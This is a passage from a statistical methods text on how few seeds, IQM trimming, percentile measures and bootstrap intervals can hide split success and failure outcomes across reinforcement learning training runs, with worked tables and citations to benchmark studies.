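The mixture model put 40% of the runs in a group near a score of 0.09 and 60% in a group near 0.80. Its BIC was 13 lower than that of a single bell curve, and a difference above 10 usually counts as very strong evidence. The dip test gave p = 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, although Sahu and Pandey write that the test "rejects unimodality".

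The two results are compatible because the BIC comparison is evidence against only one single-peaked shape, the bell curve, while the dip test needs more data to rule out every single-peaked shape. With only five runs, scoring 0%, 24%, 76%, 81% and 86%, the dip test gave p = 0.38, although a reader would already suspect two groups from those scores.

Further runs give stronger evidence than either test. When Sahu and Pandey scored only the 16 test situations that most clearly called for the "Remote" button, 7 of 23 trained agents failed almost completely, while the best scored 94%. Retraining with identical settings changed one result from 5% to 86%. An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 correct clicks out of 14 and concluded that training could not teach the agent this action. That result was probably typical of the lower group.

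The repeats must also include all the randomness that would occur in practice. When Sahu and Pandey collected a separate batch of data for each run, 3 of 10 runs scored below 10%. When they instead drew different subsets from a single batch, none of 24 runs scored that low. If the true failure rate were 30%, 24 runs without a failure would occur about 0.02% of the time. The shared batch had hidden the failures, and the shared starting networks in the offline experiments could have hidden some too.

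### How few runs miss a split

No test can find a second group that contains no runs. If a share q of all runs would fail, the probability that n independent runs all land in the same group is

q^n + (1 − q)^n.

| Share that would fail | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 30% | 37% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

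If 30% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed 34% of the time and all fail 3% of the time, so a researcher who misses the split will usually think the algorithm is reliable. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a researcher needs 9 runs at this failure rate and 29 if 10% of runs fail.

A single failure is still easy to dismiss as an outlier. If we require at least two successes and two failures, and each run has a 30% chance of failing, the chance of seeing the split is zero with three runs, 44% with five (a common number in published work), 85% with ten and 99% with twenty.

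The Cartpole results show what this does to an average. If 70% of runs score 20 and 30% score 250, the mean of three runs can take only four values:

| Runs in the better group | Mean of the three runs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 34% |
| 1 | 97 | 44% |
| 2 | 173 | 19% |
| 3 | 250 | 3% |

Three research teams could train the same algorithm with the same settings and report means of 20, 97 and 173 without any of them making a mistake.

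Small samples can also lead researchers to rank algorithms incorrectly. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times with each combination of settings, then simulated 10,000 papers that each used only a few of those runs to choose settings and compare the algorithms. With three runs, the ranking was wrong in 18% of simulated papers on Puddle World and 54% on Cliffworld, another small task. With 30 runs, the error rates were still 8% and 14%. But on Cartpole, three runs gave the wrong ranking only 7% of the time, and ten runs almost never did. A researcher can therefore rank algorithms correctly on Cartpole without learning that the individual runs split.

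## Plots and measures that keep every run visible

Suppose that ten runs of one algorithm finish with these success rates:

0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.90, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98

Three runs failed and seven learned the task. The mean is 0.67, and a band of one standard deviation (0.46) around it again excludes the failed runs and extends above a perfect score. Researchers have proposed several better plots and measures, and these ten scores are a convenient way to test them.

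### Drawing every run

The simplest plot has one thin learning curve per run. Patterson and colleagues plotted 30 maze agents this way, with a thick line for the mean, and Tanaka and Mahmood found that even 100 curves in one panel were readable. For the ten runs here, the plot would show seven curves ending near 1. The other three, the failed runs, all lie along the bottom axis and look like a single line, so a reader might conclude that one run in eight failed. Printing the number of failed runs next to that line solves this. Four methods with ten runs each would crowd a panel with 40 curves, so each method needs its own panel.

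A strip plot has one dot per run at its final score, with equal scores side by side. Here it shows three dots near 0 and seven near 1, with a wide gap between them. Strips are narrow, so one page has room for dozens of combinations of task and method. But the plot doesn't show how scores changed during training. A dot at 0 could be a run that never found the reward, or one that learned the task and lost it just before the end, as the gene-therapy agents often did.

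Smoothed density curves are a poor substitute for dots when there are only ten runs. Tanaka and Mahmood drew such curves for their samples of 100 runs, using Scott's rule to choose the amount of smoothing. For the ten scores here, that rule replaces each score with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.29. The resulting curve extends well below 0 and above 1, and its height in the empty gap is about three quarters of its height over the failed runs.

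The choice of score can also hide failures. In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point per step, so if episodes stop after 200 steps, even an agent that never reaches the goal scores no lower than −200. Patterson and colleagues trained one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made the mean look better and the runs look more alike.

They also warn against removing failed runs or replacing them with new ones. They repeated a published experiment with SAC, using 30 runs instead of the original 5. The mean matched once they added a phase of random exploration that the original paper had not mentioned, but the band from the lowest run to the highest was wider. When they kept only the best 5 of their 30 runs, both the mean and the band came much closer to the published results. They describe this selection as bad practice and did it only for the comparison. The closer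 match doesn't prove that the original researchers selected their runs, because 5 runs usually span a narrower range than 30.

### Highlighting a few runs

Tanaka and Mahmood propose run-wise percentile highlighting, a compromise between a crowded plot and a single average line. They rank the runs by average score over all of training, draw the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in strong colour, and make the rest transparent. Each highlighted line is the curve of an actual run, so it preserves any sudden jumps. For the ten runs that first found the reward between episodes 50 and 3,000, a plot over 4,000 episodes would highlight jumps at episodes 50, 800 and 3,000, whereas their mean curve looked like gradual learning.

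If the ten runs with three failures have the same order throughout training, the method highlights a failed run, the run that ended at 0.94 and one that ended at 0.98. The highlighted curves show that at least one run failed, but they would look much the same if one run had failed, or four, so the reader has to count the faint curves. Tanaka and Mahmood leave out the faint curves for clarity when they compare four algorithms in one panel. Without those curves, any number of failures from 5 to 49 in 100 runs could produce the same picture.

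Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting only the run with the median average return. On Mountain Car, that run's score fluctuated much more over time than the mean curve did, which gives a better idea of how a single agent behaves. When outcomes split into two groups, though, the median run comes from the larger group, and the plot doesn't show the smaller one.

The functional boxplot is a more elaborate alternative. It ranks curves by how much of the time they lie between pairs of other curves, shades the area covered by the most central half, and marks curves far outside that area as outliers. If two of ten runs fail, the shaded area covers only successful runs and the failures appear as outliers, although they make up a fifth of the results. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer their own method because it is easier to compute and explain, and because the edge of the boxplot's shaded area can follow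 different runs at different times.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives, for every score τ, the share of runs that scored above τ. For the ten runs, it starts at 0.8 because two runs scored exactly 0. It drops to 0.7 at a score of 0.02, stays there until 0.90, and then falls to 0 by 0.98. The height of the flat stretch, 0.7, is the success fraction, and readers can see it without choosing a threshold. Ten runs that all scored 0.67 would have the same mean, but their profile would stay at 1 until 0.67 and then drop to 0.

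Agarwal and colleagues point out that the area under the profile equals the mean when no score is negative, and that the median is where the profile crosses 0.5. They also draw a band around the profile to show its uncertainty, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the runs. One run among ten can change the profile's height by at most 0.1, however extreme its score is.

Profiles can combine many tasks. With M tasks and N runs on each, the combined profile is

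F(τ) = (1/M) Σ_m (1/N) Σ_n 1[x_(m,n) > τ],

where x_(m,n) is the score of run n on task m, rescaled so that scores on different tasks are comparable. The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Each method then needs only one curve, whatever the number of tasks.

A profile that combines runs from several tasks can't distinguish unreliable runs from difficult tasks. Suppose one algorithm succeeds in 70% of its runs on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on seven of the tasks and always fails on the other three. If their successful runs score about the same, both profiles have a plateau at 0.7. Training a few more agents and keeping the best would help the first algorithm on every task but wouldn't help the second.

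A second kind of profile can separate these cases. It averages the runs on each task, then plots the share of tasks whose average is above τ. With enough runs, the unreliable algorithm averages about 0.67 on every task, so its curve drops near τ = 0.67, while the other algorithm's curve keeps its plateau. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the first kind because it is less noisy and less sensitive to outliers. That is a good reason to prefer it for comparing algorithms overall, but plotting both could help a researcher looking for split outcomes.

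Profiles of different algorithms often cross. For example, one algorithm might score 0.95 in 70% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.6. The second has the higher profile below 0.6 and the first has the higher profile from 0.6 to 0.95, so neither is better for every purpose.

Drawing a separate profile for each task avoids the mixing problem. Tanaka and Mahmood object that this takes too much work, since their survey of two algorithms on 59 tasks would require more than a hundred profiles. But they publish just as many plots of highlighted learning curves, one for each algorithm on each task. Profiles of several algorithms can also share a panel with less crowding than sets of learning curves. The number of plots is a reason to add a numerical summary, but not a reason to prefer learning curves to profiles.

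### Measures of spread and risk

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) use separate measures for how much runs differ and how bad the worst runs are. They reject the standard deviation, which combines the two, partly because scores during training often form two groups, one near the starting level and one near the final level.

To measure how much runs differ, they use the interquartile range, which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. For the worst runs, they borrow a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. It is the average of the lowest share α of scores:

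CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the score below which a share α of the results lie. With α = 0.1 and ten runs, this is simply the score of the worst run.

Tanaka and Mahmood use a wider percentile range and divide it by the range of possible scores:

min-max IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

The table shows these measures for the ten runs and for versions of that set in which runs scoring 0.92 replace failed ones. The last row is for ten runs that all score 0. The percentiles are interpolated between neighbouring runs, which is the default in common software.

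| Failed runs out of ten | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Average of the worst tenth | Min-max IPR-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The interquartile range barely changes when one or two runs fail, because it excludes the lowest quarter of scores. A third failure raises it from 0.06 to 0.73. A researcher who reported only this measure could describe an algorithm with a 20% failure rate as highly consistent. The average of the worst tenth falls to 0 at the first failure, but it stays there however many more runs fail. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures.

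Min-max IPR-90 has a similar jump at a lower failure rate. In a very large sample with two tight groups, it is small when fewer than 5% of runs fail, close to 100% when 5% to 95% fail, and small again above that. It detects much rarer failures than the interquartile range does, but it has the same value at failure rates of 10% and 90%. The average of the worst tenth changes more gradually. If successful runs score 0.95 and 5% of runs fail completely, this average is about 0.48, and it reaches 0 when 10% fail.

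#### Comparing methods across tasks

Measures of spread and risk can show differences between algorithms that a typical score leaves out. Chan and colleagues trained SAC and TD3 on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. The two algorithms had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari results used five runs per game, so an average of the worst tenth or twentieth of runs would come from a single run.

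To combine tasks, they rank the algorithms on each task and average the ranks. Ranks allow comparisons across tasks with very different scores, but they discard the size of the differences, so a spread of 0.02 against 0.01 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.01. An algorithm that never learns a task, as in the last row of the table, would also get the best rank for consistency.

To deal with consistent failure, Tanaka and Mahmood excluded 27 of the 48 tasks in their comparison of four algorithms. On each of these, at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000. On the remaining 21, min-max IPR-90 averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. Excluding tasks this way removes those that one algorithm solves reliably and another never solves, which matter a great deal when choosing between the two. As a check, they averaged each algorithm's IPR-90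 over all the tasks on which its own 95th-percentile run scored above 200, and the order stayed the same.

The percentiles are often as informative as the distance between them. On five Atari games, DQN and Rainbow had similar average spreads, 17% and 14% of the score range respectively. But Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 49% of the range, while DQN's 95th percentile averaged 28%, so even a poor run of Rainbow usually beat a good run of DQN.

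Dividing by the score range works well when the limits are known, as in the DeepMind Control Suite. For other robot tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns they observed in their experiments. A new algorithm with a record return would widen that range and make every older algorithm look more consistent.

### Tolerance intervals

The percentiles of ten runs describe only those runs, but a researcher usually wants to know about future runs of the same algorithm. A tolerance interval is a range that should contain a stated share of all possible runs, with a stated level of confidence. Patterson and colleagues typically aim for 90% of runs with 95% confidence. With more runs, the interval approaches the true range of the middle 90%, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shrinks to a point.

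The method sorts the scores, uses the binomial distribution to find how many runs the interval can safely leave out, and removes half of that number from each end. With few runs the number is small, so the interval is wide. With ten runs it is zero, so the interval for the example goes from the lowest score, 0.00, to the highest, 0.98.

Even that interval doesn't meet the stated goal. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) gives an exact formula for scores with a continuous distribution. The range from the lowest to the highest of N runs contains at least a share 1 − ε of all possible runs with confidence

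1 − (1 − ε)^(N−1) × [1 + (N − 1)ε].

With ten runs, a researcher can be only 26% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest result contains at least 90% of all possible runs. Reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs. With ten, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the range contains at least about 60% of all possible runs.

No formula can avoid this without assuming something about the distribution's shape. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Robbins proved that tolerance limits valid for any distribution must come from the sorted observations. *Mean-Tilted Intervals* (2026), which tests several methods on simulated data, leaves out the smallest samples because they can't support a 95% guarantee.

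The 26% figure is less serious than it sounds when outcomes fall into tight groups. If successful runs always score between 0.88 and 0.99, those outside the observed range miss it by only a few hundredths. Missing an entire group is a more serious error. Ten runs will rarely all succeed when 30% of runs fail, but they usually will when only 5% fail, and the range from lowest to highest score then doesn't show that failures occur.

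### What a 5th percentile means with ten runs

Tanaka and Mahmood accept that tolerance intervals are rigorous, but they consider the extra complexity unnecessary for describing how much runs vary, and they worry that it makes results harder to interpret. They prefer a plain percentile range, noting that sample percentiles converge to the true ones as the number of runs grows.

That argument is strongest for large samples like theirs. With 100 runs ranked by score, min-max IPR-90 uses the 5th and 95th, while a tolerance interval for the same 90% share can use the 2nd and 98th. These ranges will usually be similar, so omitting the correction does little harm.

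With ten runs, the 5th percentile falls at position 0.5 in the sorted list, where there is no run. Tanaka and Mahmood define a percentile as the score at the nearest whole position, so the worst run is the 5th percentile whenever there are fewer than 30 runs. When one run in ten fails, software that interpolates can put the 5th percentile at 0.405, a score that no run is close to, and give a min-max IPR-90 of 57.5% instead of 98%.

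The worst of ten runs is not a good estimate of the true 5th percentile. On average, about 9% of all possible runs would score below it, and in 95% of experiments that share would be between 0.3% and 31%. A score reported as the "5th percentile" could therefore be a very rare result in one paper and a fairly ordinary one in another.

Split outcomes cause trouble even in large samples. The formula that Tanaka and Mahmood cite for the variance of a sample percentile is

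q(1 − q) / (n f(ξ)²),

where q is the percentile as a fraction, n is the number of runs and f(ξ) is the density of scores at the true percentile. Between two groups the density is close to zero, so the variance is enormous. Suppose that exactly 5% of all possible runs fail, as in the long tail that Patterson and colleagues found on PuddleWorld. In an experiment with 100 runs, at least five fail 56% of the time, which puts the 5th percentile near 0. In the other 44% of experiments, it is near the scores of successful runs. Two careful teams could report min-max IPR-90 values of 98% and 8% for the same algorithm.

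Tolerance intervals are more conservative in this case because they start further out in the tail. But according to *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), they are often wider than necessary in small and medium samples. Their endpoints have to be actual observations, so the researcher can't choose an interval with exactly 95% confidence and must take the next wider one.

Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the accuracy of their measures depends on the number of runs, but they argue that even with five runs, a percentile range describes the observed scores better than a standard deviation does. That is true of the ten scores here. With so few runs, however, "lowest to highest of ten runs" is a more accurate label than "5th to 95th percentile", and a strip of ten dots would show every score without taking up more space.

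## Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals when runs split

Many recent papers summarize their runs with an interquartile mean (IQM) and a bootstrap confidence interval, following Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed these tools for comparing algorithms over a benchmark of many tasks when researchers can do only three to ten runs per task. Researchers also use them to summarize several runs on a single task, where the IQM can hide every failure if outcomes split.

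### The Atari 100k study

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent may train for only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Researchers rescale the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They average each algorithm's runs on each game and usually report the median of the 26 averages. Most published results came from three or five runs per game.

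Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see how much the median depended on which runs were drawn. It varied a lot. Some published medians were far too high or too low, and an algorithm called DER, which had looked worse than OTR in the published results, was probably better. With five runs, the 95% interval for the advantage of another algorithm, SPR, over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. Reliable medians took 50 to 100 runs per game.

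The median was also biased. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, more than a third of its average lead over a version of DrQ.

The mean's weakness is that one game can inflate it. On a larger benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms had rescaled scores above 50 on a single game, James Bond. A score of 50 there adds about 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as playing all 55 games at human level would.

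### How the tools work

The IQM is a compromise between the mean and the median. With N runs on each of M tasks, a researcher pools all n = NM scores, sorts them from x_(1) to x_(n), drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest:

IQM = (x_(k+1) + … + x_(n−k)) / (n − 2k),

where k is n/4 rounded down. Ten runs on each Atari 100k game give 260 scores, and the IQM averages the middle 130. A single extreme game can't dominate it, and it detected a given improvement with far fewer runs than the median did. It was also less biased. Between 3 runs and 100, SPR's expected IQM differed by only 0.006, and its expected median by 0.05.

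To measure uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task separately, draw N runs at random from its N runs, with replacement. Some runs then appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Pool the drawn scores and compute the IQM, or any other statistic.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 50,000.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

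"Stratified" refers to the first step, which keeps the number of runs per task fixed. The method treats the observed runs as the only possible runs, so it can't account for a kind of outcome that none of them had.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score γ:

gap = average of max(0, γ − x) over all runs.

The target is usually 1, and a lower gap is better. Scores above the target count as a shortfall of zero, so an excellent result on one task can't make up for a failure on another.

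### The IQM of a single split task

Suppose that every run on one task scores either 0 or 1, and a share q of them succeed. In the sorted list, the failures come first and the successes last. If q is 0.25 or less, all of the successes are in the top quarter, which the IQM discards. If q is 0.75 or more, all of the failures are in the discarded bottom quarter. In between, the successes that remain make up a share q − 0.25 of all runs, and the middle half is a share 0.5, so

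IQM = (q − 0.25) / 0.5 = 2q − 0.5.

| Success fraction q | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm that fails in a quarter of its runs gets the same perfect IQM as one that never fails. The median is even worse because it hides any failure rate below one half.

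The IQM hides rare successes in the same way. In the E-maze, eight PPO runs were at 0% and two at about 50%, so their IQM is 0%. A researcher who saw only the IQM would not know that any agent had learned to reach the reward.

When the success fraction is near the middle of its range, the IQM moves two points for every point that the fraction moves. Raising the fraction from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, raises the IQM from 0.3 to 0.7. This exaggerates chance variation as well as real differences. On a task where about half of the runs succeed, the IQM is roughly twice as noisy as the mean, even though low noise is the main reason to use it with few runs. Trimming also isn't needed to remove outlying scores like the one on James Bond, because every score here is 0 or 1.

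With few runs, the rounding in k matters. The formula drops nothing from a set of three runs, so their IQM is their mean. It drops one run from each end of a set of five, two from a set of ten and seven from a set of thirty, and up to that many failures can have no effect on the IQM. If each run has a 30% chance of failing, the IQM is perfect 53% of the time with five runs and 38% of the time with ten.

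The ten scores from the previous section, three of them from failed runs, show how abrupt the change can be. In the other rows, runs scoring 0.92 replace the failed ones, as before.

| Failed runs out of ten | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 0.852 | 0.945 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.945 | 0.940 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.945 | 0.790 |

Two failures lower the IQM by 0.003, and the third lowers it by 0.15.

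### Sparse tasks within a benchmark

Pooling many tasks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose three algorithms are each run ten times on every task in a 20-task benchmark. On 16 of the tasks, every run scores 0.8. The other four tasks have sparse rewards, and a run that finds the reward scores 0.8. On these tasks, algorithm A never finds the reward, B finds it in half of its runs, and C always finds it.

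| Algorithm | Zeros among 200 scores | Mean | Median of task averages | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 20 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The IQM discards the 50 lowest scores, which include every zero. Real scores are less uniform, so C would usually have a slightly higher IQM than A, because changing a zero to a high score moves the other scores down the ranking and some low ones out of the middle half. The size of that gain depends on how spread out the middle scores are, not on how badly the failed runs did.

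The IQM excludes extreme scores partly by design. Patterson and colleagues note that some Atari games, such as Pong, are nearly trivial, while others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible without prior knowledge. Both kinds can distort a comparison. They consulted the IQM's proposers, who had intended it for collections of tasks like this. Montezuma's Revenge is also one of the sparse-reward games where Lyle and colleagues saw features collapse. An IQM over Atari is therefore likely to leave out the games that matter most to someone studying exploration.

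*FERPO* (2026) applies the IQM as intended, across 22 simulated control tasks. Because the number of runs per task ranges from 7 to 20, the method gives each task the same total weight, 1/22, before trimming. If every run failed on five of the tasks, those runs would still fit within the lowest quarter of scores, which the IQM discards. The paper also plots each task separately, so a reader could find such failures there.

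### Trimming the seeds of one task

Other papers apply the IQM to repeated runs of one task, often at every point of a learning curve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports nine runs per environment and, at each iteration, drops the two best and two worst and averages the other five. The stated reason is that returns are heavy-tailed or bimodal in several of its settings.

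That is a sensible reason when the distribution has a heavy tail and the reader wants to know about a typical run, but a poor one when the distribution is bimodal, because trimming can remove the smaller group. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, a set of nine runs has a 74% chance of containing at most two failures, in which case the IQM excludes any failures.

*CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, plots interquartile means over five runs for tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles. Each point is the average of the middle three runs, so one run that never succeeds has no more effect than one that does slightly worse than the rest. The shaded bands come from a stratified bootstrap, which for a single task is the same as an ordinary bootstrap of its five runs.

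The IQM also changes the shape of a learning curve. The ten runs in the earlier example jump from 0 to 1 when they find the reward, between episodes 50 and 3,000. Their IQM stays at 0 until the third run succeeds at episode 290, and it reaches 1 when the eighth succeeds at episode 1,390. Two runs are still at 0 then, and the mean doesn't reach 1 until the last one succeeds at episode 3,000. A reader of the IQM curve would think that the agents had solved the task in less than half that time.

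Using different summaries for different tasks avoids some of these problems. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Martinez, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained DQN and several related algorithms with a method that updates the feature-extracting part of the network faster than the rest. They report the IQM of 30 runs for four simplified Atari games. With this method, DQN's final IQM on Breakout rose from about 19 to 66.

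For Deep Sea, Martinez and colleagues instead report the share of runs that solved the task. On a 10-row version with added randomness, nearly all runs of their method succeeded, compared with about 20% of ordinary Bootstrapped DQN runs. If they had scored each run 0 or 1 and taken the IQM, ordinary Bootstrapped DQN would have received a 0, because the IQM drops the seven best of 30 runs, which would include all six successes.

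Patterson and colleagues object to trimming because it can remove real properties of an algorithm. They saw rare, catastrophic DQN failures in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site until the episode ended. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Dropping these runs makes DQN look more dependable than it is. Patterson and colleagues accept the IQM when a researcher wants to know that quantity, but not as a convenient way to use fewer runs.

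### What the accompanying measures add

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the IQM together with performance profiles, where failed runs remain visible, and the optimality gap. When scores are 0 or 1 and the target is 1, the gap is 1 − q, so every failure increases it.

The gap is even more informative when the target is just low enough for every successful run to reach it. For the ten scores with three failures, 0.9 is such a target. The gap is then 0.268, and dividing it by the target gives 0.298, very close to the 0.3 share of runs that failed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting this ratio for a range of targets when there is no natural choice.

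With a target of 1, the gap is less useful on tasks where no score can exceed 1, because it then equals 1 minus the mean, as Agarwal and colleagues note for the DeepMind Control Suite. The ten scores have a gap of 0.33, but so would ten runs that all scored 0.67. Readers can tell from the gap that the IQM has left something out, but they need a profile or a plot of the runs to see what.

Agarwal and colleagues also mention the mean of the lowest quarter of scores, which complements the IQM better. For a split task, this mean is 0 until q reaches 0.75, the point where the IQM reaches its maximum, and then rises as 4q − 3. An algorithm that fails in 10% of its runs has an IQM of 1 but a lowest-quarter mean of 0.6.

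They also recommend the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another, with ties counting as half. For scores of 0 or 1 and success fractions q_X and q_Y, it equals

0.5 + (q_X − q_Y)/2.

An algorithm that always succeeds has a 62.5% probability of improvement over one that fails a quarter of the time, although both have an IQM of 1.

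On the 55 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that algorithms ranked differently by IQM than by optimality gap. Recent algorithms had improved in general but seemed to do worse on games where agents were still below human level, a difference that reporting only one measure would have hidden.

*Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) follows the advice for single tasks by reporting an IQM over 20 runs of each task and a separate performance profile. The IQM leaves out the five lowest runs, so it could hide up to five failures, but the profile would show them.

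### Intervals that are too narrow

A confidence interval for the mean can be narrow even when the runs differ widely, because it narrows as runs are added. If 70% of runs score 1 and the rest score 0, a standard 95% interval extends about 0.28 to either side of the mean with 10 runs and about 0.03 with 1,000. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.46 in both cases.

With few runs, the bootstrap interval can also miss the true mean. If five runs all succeed, every bootstrap sample contains only successes, so the interval goes from 1 to 1. With a true failure rate of 30%, five runs all succeed 17% of the time. The interval computed from the standard deviation is the same, because the observed standard deviation is zero.

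The table lists every possible result of five such runs. The true mean is 0.7.

| Successes | 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | Contains 0.7? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 to 1.0 | No | 17% |
| 4 | 0.4 to 1.0 | Yes | 36% |
| 3 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Yes | 31% |
| 2 | 0.0 to 0.8 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | 0.0 to 0.6 | No | 3% |
| 0 | 0.0 to 0.0 | No | 0.2% |

The 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean in only 80% of experiments. Most misses occur when all five runs succeed, which makes the algorithm look perfectly reliable.

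The bootstrap interval misses more often when failures are rarer. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, ten runs all succeed 35% of the time, and the interval then has zero width. Intervals designed for proportions avoid this. After 50 successes in 50 runs, Corazza and colleagues still give a range of 92.9% to 100% for the chance that a new run succeeds.

Bootstrap intervals for the IQM can have zero width even when some runs have failed. If 2 of 20 runs fail and the rest score 1, the IQM is 1. A bootstrap sample's IQM drops below 1 only if the sample contains at least six failures. About 1% of samples do, which is too few to affect the 2.5th percentile, so the 95% interval is 1 to 1.

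### How often intervals miss in practice

Patterson and colleagues took ten DQN training runs on PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs do very badly, and computed several kinds of interval for the mean. None of the ten runs did very badly, and four of the intervals were too optimistic, excluding the mean they had estimated from 250 runs.

The sample Bernstein interval did contain that mean. It assumes very little about how the scores are distributed, but it covered most of the range of possible means. Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm with this method, compared with 30 runs with the bootstrap.

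They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on PuddleWorld. That seems optimistic as a general rule, because at a 5% failure rate, 36% of experiments with 20 runs contain no failures. Patterson and colleagues conclude from their study of DQN on Lunar Lander that a researcher who ran only three seeds would most likely report the mean of the high-scoring group and miss the algorithm's instability.

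To test intervals more systematically, Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 200 times on each Atari 100k game. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the 95% interval from a set contained the value from all 200 runs. For medians and IQMs over the whole benchmark, bootstrap intervals were accurate with ten runs per game. With three runs per game, the intervals contained the 200-run value less than 95% of the time, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to use a higher confidence level.

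Part of this shortfall arises because, when a bootstrap redraws N runs, the variance it gives for their mean is on average only (N − 1)/N of the true value. With three runs per task, the interval for an average over many tasks is about 18% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 89% of the time. Adding more tasks doesn't correct this, but using ten runs per task raises the coverage to about 94%.

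Intervals for a single game were much less reliable. They needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games they still fell short of 95% coverage with 30 runs. Scores in most games were skewed, had heavy tails or formed several groups. An average over 26 games is easier to estimate because errors on different games partly cancel, but someone studying one sparse-reward task doesn't have that advantage.

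With only one run per task, a bootstrap within tasks always redraws the same run, so the interval has zero width. For algorithms with one or two published runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues therefore redrew the games as well. These intervals were much wider, but they are for a different quantity, the algorithm's performance on another set of games.

### Three seeds against twenty

*CRAX* measures how intervals narrow as runs are added, using eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with 20 seeds each. Averaged over tasks and algorithms, half the width of the 95% interval for the final score was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the bands of different algorithms overlapped for most of training, so their order remained unclear.

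The intervals narrowed only slowly beyond five seeds on most tasks, and the paper uses ten for its main results. That choice is reasonable for estimating a mean on tasks where runs are similar. With ten seeds, the half-width of the intervals was about 5% on the easiest tasks but about 30% on the hardest.

The hardest tasks still had interval half-widths of about 30% with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn a useful policy. Doubling the number of runs normally narrows an interval by about 29%. If the width hardly changes, the added runs have probably increased the observed spread, for example by including a few new failures.

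On the two tasks mentioned earlier, where the first three runs happened to agree, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. A researcher who adds runs only while the interval looks wide would have stopped at three.

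## Success fractions and how many runs they need

When runs either learn a task or fail, the simplest summary is a count, such as "seven of ten runs succeeded". The success fraction is the share of runs that reach a stated threshold within the training budget. Every additional failure lowers it, whereas an interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of runs, which may include all the failures.

Before looking at any results, the researcher should fix:

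- the score, for instance the success rate over the last 100 test episodes;
- the threshold a run must reach;
- the budget;
- the number of runs.

The researcher then reports the number of runs that passed, the total number of runs, a confidence interval for the success fraction, and the scores of the successful runs. Of the ten scores from earlier, three are near 0 and seven are between 0.90 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, 7 of 10 runs succeed, the 95% interval is 40% to 89%, and the mean score of the successful runs is 0.95.

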